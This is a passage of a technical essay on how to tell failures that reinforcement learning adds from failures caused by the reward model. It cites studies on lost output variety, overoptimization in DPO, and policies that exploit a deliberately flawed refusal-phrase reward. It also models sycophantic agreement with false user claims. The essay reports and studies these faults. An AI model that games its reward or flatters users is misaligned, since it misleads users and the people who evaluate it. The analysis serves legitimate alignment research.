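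## Which failures does reinforcement learning add on its own?

A failure comes from RL if the trained policy shows it but neither best-of-n sampling nor the tilted policy does with the same reward. The test needs both comparisons because best-of-n sampling can miss a rare answer that the reward model greatly overrates, while the tilted policy may return it often. In that case the failure comes from the reward model, even if it appears after RL and not in best-of-n sampling.

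Loss of variety, where a policy gives much the same answer every time a user asks a question, is a good fault to test this way. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can favor a style but can't directly reward a policy for repeating itself.

### Variety under three methods

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts. They compared a supervised policy, best-of-16 sampling from that policy, and a policy that PPO trained from it with a KL penalty of 0.05. Best-of-16 and PPO used the same reward model and the same starting policy, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one for Claude 2. But the researchers took n and the KL penalty from earlier work and did not match the optimization pressure of the two methods.

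PPO did not harm quality in general. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person, and best-of-16 sampling won most often, followed by PPO and then the supervised policy. The order was the same on news articles, which the policies had not trained on. On a second task, following instructions, PPO beat best-of-16 sampling on every test set and held up much better than the supervised policy on the test least like the training data.

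Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and scored how much they varied in wording, meaning and logical content. The PPO policy's summaries of a single post varied much less in wording and meaning than the supervised policy's. The researchers also compared summaries of different posts, taking one from each, to see whether the policy used the same style regardless of the post. In this comparison, PPO scored only slightly lower than the supervised policy, and best-of-16 sampling scored about the same as the supervised policy or higher. Variety in logical content hardly differed between the methods.

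The researchers reasonably concluded that the reward model alone can't explain PPO's drift toward one style, because best-of-16 sampling used the same scores and produced better summaries without losing variety across posts. But that drift was small. PPO lost much more variety within single posts, and there the researchers compared it only with the supervised policy. Best-of-16 sampling must also reduce variety within a single post somewhat, since it returns only summaries near the top of the score range. Measuring this would take 256 summaries of each post, in 16 groups of 16. Without that measurement, it isn't clear how much of the larger loss PPO added.

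A test of the KL penalty gives better evidence against RL. Kirk and colleagues trained policies with penalties of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. A stronger penalty should preserve variety because it keeps the policy closer to its starting point, but they found that stronger penalties reduced variety and generally made the summaries worse. The reward model's scores can't explain this, because the tilted policy approaches the starting policy as the penalty grows, whatever the reward model prefers. If the scores had a standard deviation of one point, a penalty of 1 would leave the tilted policy only 0.5 nats from the start, while a penalty of 0.05 would allow 200 nats. So even perfect RL might have lost much of its variety at the penalty used for the main results, but it should have kept most of it at the strongest penalty, where the training run probably missed its target. The sweep covers only one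 task and model, and the researchers left the cause to later work.

Variety can also disappear before RL begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

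| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL on the pretrained model) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, especially in the Think line, whose examples came from only two other models. On average, RL on its own removed little, although it used no KL penalty. But on grade-school math problems, it removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety from the Instruct line, the largest loss at any stage after supervised fine-tuning. The RL here rewarded answers that a program could check, so these figures may not carry over to RL against a reward model. A 2024 paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, likewise found that the supervised and reward-based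 stages affect different kinds of variety, one in the choice of each next word and one in whole answers.

### How a training run can miss its target

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* distinguishes between choosing the wrong target for the policy and failing to reach the right one in training. Leaving out the KL penalty is the first kind of mistake, because the policy with the highest average score puts all its probability on the single best-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. If training produces this policy, the fault lies in the developer's choice of target, not in the reward model or the training algorithm.

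Real runs stop long before that extreme, which helps explain how RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety. But *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, found that RL without a penalty scored well on its training reward but badly on variety and on quality measures not used in training. A KL penalty reduced the problem, but it also lowered the reward by more than 10 points for the same amount of computation. Some developers stop training at a chosen KL divergence instead of adding a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that this works about as well in practice, but that the proof about the tilted policy may no longer apply.

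Even with a penalty, training can miss the tilted policy. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) studies rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, so only the penalty favors a varied mixture over a single repeated answer. Perfect RL with a very weak penalty would remove the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their original proportions. But a neural network may not be able to represent that policy exactly, and RL then produces the best policy the network can represent.

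Dymetman gives a small example with three correct answers and two wrong ones. The table compares two of his policies with the results of best-of-n sampling, which breaks ties at random.

| Policy | Correct answer A | Correct answer B | Correct answer C | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10% | 22% | 18% | 50% |
| Varied policy | 19% | 41% | 33% | 7% |
| Narrow policy | 5% | 5% | 88% | 2% |
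| Best-of-4 sampling | 19% | 41% | 34% | 6% |
| Best-of-6 sampling | 20% | 43% | 35% | 2% |

If a network could represent only the varied policy or the narrow one, RL would settle on the narrow one whenever the penalty was below about 0.064, because its five extra points of accuracy would outweigh its greater distance from the starting policy. Best-of-6 sampling is as accurate as the narrow policy and doesn't change the balance among the correct answers. So with a right-or-wrong reward, any shift in that balance after RL comes from the training, not the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in several fields have seen RL policies settle on a few of many equally rewarded solutions.

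Karouzos and colleagues separated these two effects on tasks with checkable answers, but they measured all of post-training, not just RL. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained when counting only correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, 38% remained, so most of that loss came from writing fewer wrong answers, which best-of-n sampling would also cause.

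Training can also miss the tilted policy because shared weights can spread a habit from one kind of prompt to another. Suppose that on 80% of training prompts the reward model rightly gives an extra point for going along with the user. On the other 20% the user makes a false claim, and a correction scores two points more than agreement. In the extreme case, the policy can only become more or less agreeable on all prompts at once. Agreement then scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points more than disagreement on average, so RL makes the policy more agreeable everywhere. If it started by agreeing half the time, then at β = 2 it would end up agreeing with 69% of false claims. The tilted policy would agree with 2% of them, and best-of-2 sampling with 25%. Real networks can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, so the effect would be smaller, but it grows as the policy treats them more alike.

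Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models rely more on simple features. During DPO training, an answer's length predicted the change in its probability much better in a model with 1 billion parameters than in models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion, and better when the developer allowed less KL divergence. They suggest that a policy with little room to change learns the simplest pattern in the data and applies it widely. Agreement may be such a pattern, though they did not test it.

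Each round of RL starts from the policy that the previous round produced, so changes can compound. If each round doubled the odds of some style of answer, 20 rounds would multiply them about a million times, while best-of-64 sampling can multiply them at most 64 times. The policy can therefore reach answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. If the reward model overrates those answers, the tilted policy usually favors them too, and the reward model is at fault.

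### Measuring the distance to the tilted policy

A researcher can estimate what the tilted policy would do without training anything, by drawing answers from the starting policy, scoring them, and giving each one a weight of e^(βr). The agreeing answers' share of the total weight is roughly how often the tilted policy would agree. Here are eight invented answers to a prompt that contains a false claim.

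| Answer | Score | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Correction | 0.5 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Correction | 1 | 2.7 | 55 |
| Correction | 1 | 2.7 | 55 |
| Correction | 1.5 | 4.5 | 403 |
| Agreement | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Agreement | 1 | 2.7 | 55 |
| Agreement | 2 | 7.4 | 2,981 |
| Agreeing share of the weight | | 47% | 85% |

The starting policy agrees in three of eight answers, or 37.5%. If a policy trained at β = 1 agreed 70% of the time, the reward would account for the rise to 47%, and the remaining 23 points would be evidence that the RL is at fault. A real test would need far more answers and many prompts.

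The same samples help measure how far the whole policy is from its target. An identity that Dymetman uses throughout his analysis gives the KL divergence of the trained policy from the tilted one as

log Z − β × (trained policy's average score) + (trained policy's KL divergence from the start).

Z is the average weight. In the example it is 2.96 at β = 1, so log Z is 1.09. If the trained policy averaged 1.4 points and had moved 0.9 nats, it would be 1.09 − 1.4 + 0.9 = 0.59 nats from the tilted policy, compared with zero for a perfect run.

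The method becomes unreliable when a few answers carry most of the weight. At β = 4, the last answer in the table has 84% of the total weight. If the researcher had happened not to draw it, the estimated rate of agreement would have been 10% instead of 85%. At β = 1, the estimate would also have dropped a lot, from 47% to 23%, but a bigger sample would soon fix that.

When scores follow a normal distribution, weighting reduces the effective sample size to a fraction e^(−2d) of the original, where d is the tilted policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. For 10,000 samples, the effective sample size is about 3,700 at 0.5 nats, 25 at 3 nats and less than one at 5 nats. Many RL runs go far beyond 5 nats.

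With too few samples, the estimate of Z is usually too small, because the researcher is likely to miss the answers with huge weights. The trained policy then looks closer to the tilted policy than it is. The formula may even give a negative distance, which is impossible and shows that the estimate has failed. A researcher can check Z on the trained policy's answers by giving each one a weight of e^(βr) times its probability under the starting policy divided by its probability under the trained one. The average weight should again be Z, and a large mismatch means at least one estimate is wrong.

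The test also needs a value of β. A run without a KL penalty has none, and algorithms that rescale the scores during training change what β means. In those cases, the natural choice is the β at which the tilted policy has the same average score as the trained policy.

### Keeping the reward and changing the algorithm

Another kind of ablation compares several RL algorithms on one reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with models that answer questions about images and should refuse dangerous requests. For this test they built a deliberately terrible reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. They compared three algorithms:

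- GRPO, the algorithm used in the rubric experiments
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each answer with the average of the others but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the spread of the scores
- DAPO, a variant of GRPO that sets separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower an answer's probability

A much larger model then judged how often each policy exploited the reward.

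| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |

The results for GRPO and RLOO are ranges over the three model sizes. RLOO did the most damage on harmless questions. At 8 billion parameters, the judge rated 86% of RLOO's answers to these questions worse than the starting policy's.

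The reward is still at fault here, not RL, and the algorithms differ in how fully they exploit it. Best-of-n sampling would change very little, because the starting policy would rarely write the exact phrase and all its other answers would tie at −1. But the phrase scores 6 points higher than every other answer, so even at β = 1 its odds would be about 400 times higher under the tilted policy than under the starting policy.

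The paper also introduces a measure for telling faults that RL creates from faults the policy already had. It is the rate of exploitation among answers that score higher than the starting policy's answer to the same prompt. In several settings this rate was higher than the rate over all answers, and Yao, Wang and colleagues conclude that RL was actively creating failures. The comparison helps rule out the starting policy as the cause. But it points to the reward rather than the algorithm, because the bad answers are concentrated among those whose scores went up. A fault that RL added on its own would be at least as common among answers whose scores did not rise.

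Changing the reward also had a large effect. In the same study, the smallest model exploited the reward 42.6% of the time when the reward checked only the form of the answer, and 25.5% of the time when it also checked for keywords from a reference answer.

Two smaller comparisons also measured side effects. *Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas, using the same reward with GRPO and with PPO.

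| | Starting model | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.77 | 4.14 | 3.56 |
| Feasibility | 4.02 | 3.82 | 4.09 |
| Effectiveness | 4.16 | 4.46 | 4.24 |

GRPO made the ideas more novel and effective but less feasible, while PPO made them a little more feasible and less novel. The differences are modest, and each column describes one trained model. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the scores lost variety in the same way as PPO. Adding a second training signal, which rewards music that resembles real examples, restored variety with both algorithms. Since the same change to the reward fixed the same failure in both, the details of either algorithm are unlikely to have caused it.

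Many comparisons of algorithms report only scores, so they don't show which failures reinforcement learning adds. *AgentGym-RL* (2025), for instance, found that GRPO with a 3-billion-parameter model beat a REINFORCE-type method with a 7-billion-parameter model on several agent tasks, but did not report whether the policies had developed new failures.

Distilling best-of-n sampling would test RL more directly. The researcher trains the policy to imitate the answers that best-of-n sampling selects, which changes the weights without RL. Repeating this, each time sampling from the newly trained policy, is a form of expert iteration. Choosing the best of four answers, each already the best of four, is the same as choosing the best of 16, so m rounds of perfectly distilled best-of-4 sampling equal best-of-4^m sampling from the original policy. Three rounds should therefore match best-of-64 sampling.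 If the distilled policy flatters users more than best-of-64 sampling does, the difference must come from updating the weights, because the reward and the intended optimization pressure are the same. Ten rounds would correspond to an n of about a million, far more than anyone would sample directly.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues also found overoptimization with DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, none of which uses a separate reward model. They tested each method with seven strengths of KL penalty. When the penalty was weak, the 6.9-billion-parameter model usually wrote its best summaries after seeing only a quarter of the data, and its summaries then got worse as its KL divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw with reward models can therefore happen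 without RL or a reward model that scores newly written answers.

The researchers attribute the problem to comparisons that don't fully determine how the trained policy should behave. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons, one favoring the first answer over the second and the other favoring the second over the first. If the starting policy writes both equally often, the training loss is lowest when the trained policy does too. A policy can meet this condition by splitting its answers evenly between the two, or by writing each of them equally rarely and nearly always giving the third answer, which no rater has seen. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences that were not in the data.

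In DPO, it is hard to tell whether the reward or the optimizer is at fault, because the trained policy defines the reward. Among policies of the same size, those whose implicit rewards predicted people's choices more accurately did not reliably write better summaries. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in summary quality and may have made it worse.

### Do algorithms differ only in pressure?

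All these differences may arise only because a more aggressive algorithm moves further along the same curve, and some of the evidence supports this. In the experiments with the refusal phrase, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and exploited it more than GRPO, which was the slowest. IPO overoptimized less than DPO, but it also had a lower KL divergence at the same penalty setting, so part of its advantage came from weaker optimization. Gao and colleagues' curves for PPO and best-of-n sampling also looked much alike when plotted against proxy score.

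Optimization pressure doesn't explain every failure. Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, which should have reduced the pressure and restored variety, but variety fell further. Pressure also can't easily explain why Gui and colleagues got much longer answers from DPO at similar win rates. The effect of model size on DAPO is harder to interpret. DAPO exploited the refusal reward as much as RLOO did in the smallest model and as little as GRPO did in the largest. This could mean that DAPO applies less pressure to larger models, or that larger models are less prone to exploiting the reward under the same pressure.

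Plotting the fault against the proxy score for each algorithm would help separate these possibilities. If the algorithms differ only in pressure, their points will fall on one curve. If one algorithm's points lie above the others at the same score, it is adding some of the fault. None of the algorithm comparisons above measured sycophancy, so we can't tell from them whether pressure or something else in the training raised mimicry during Claude 2's RL.
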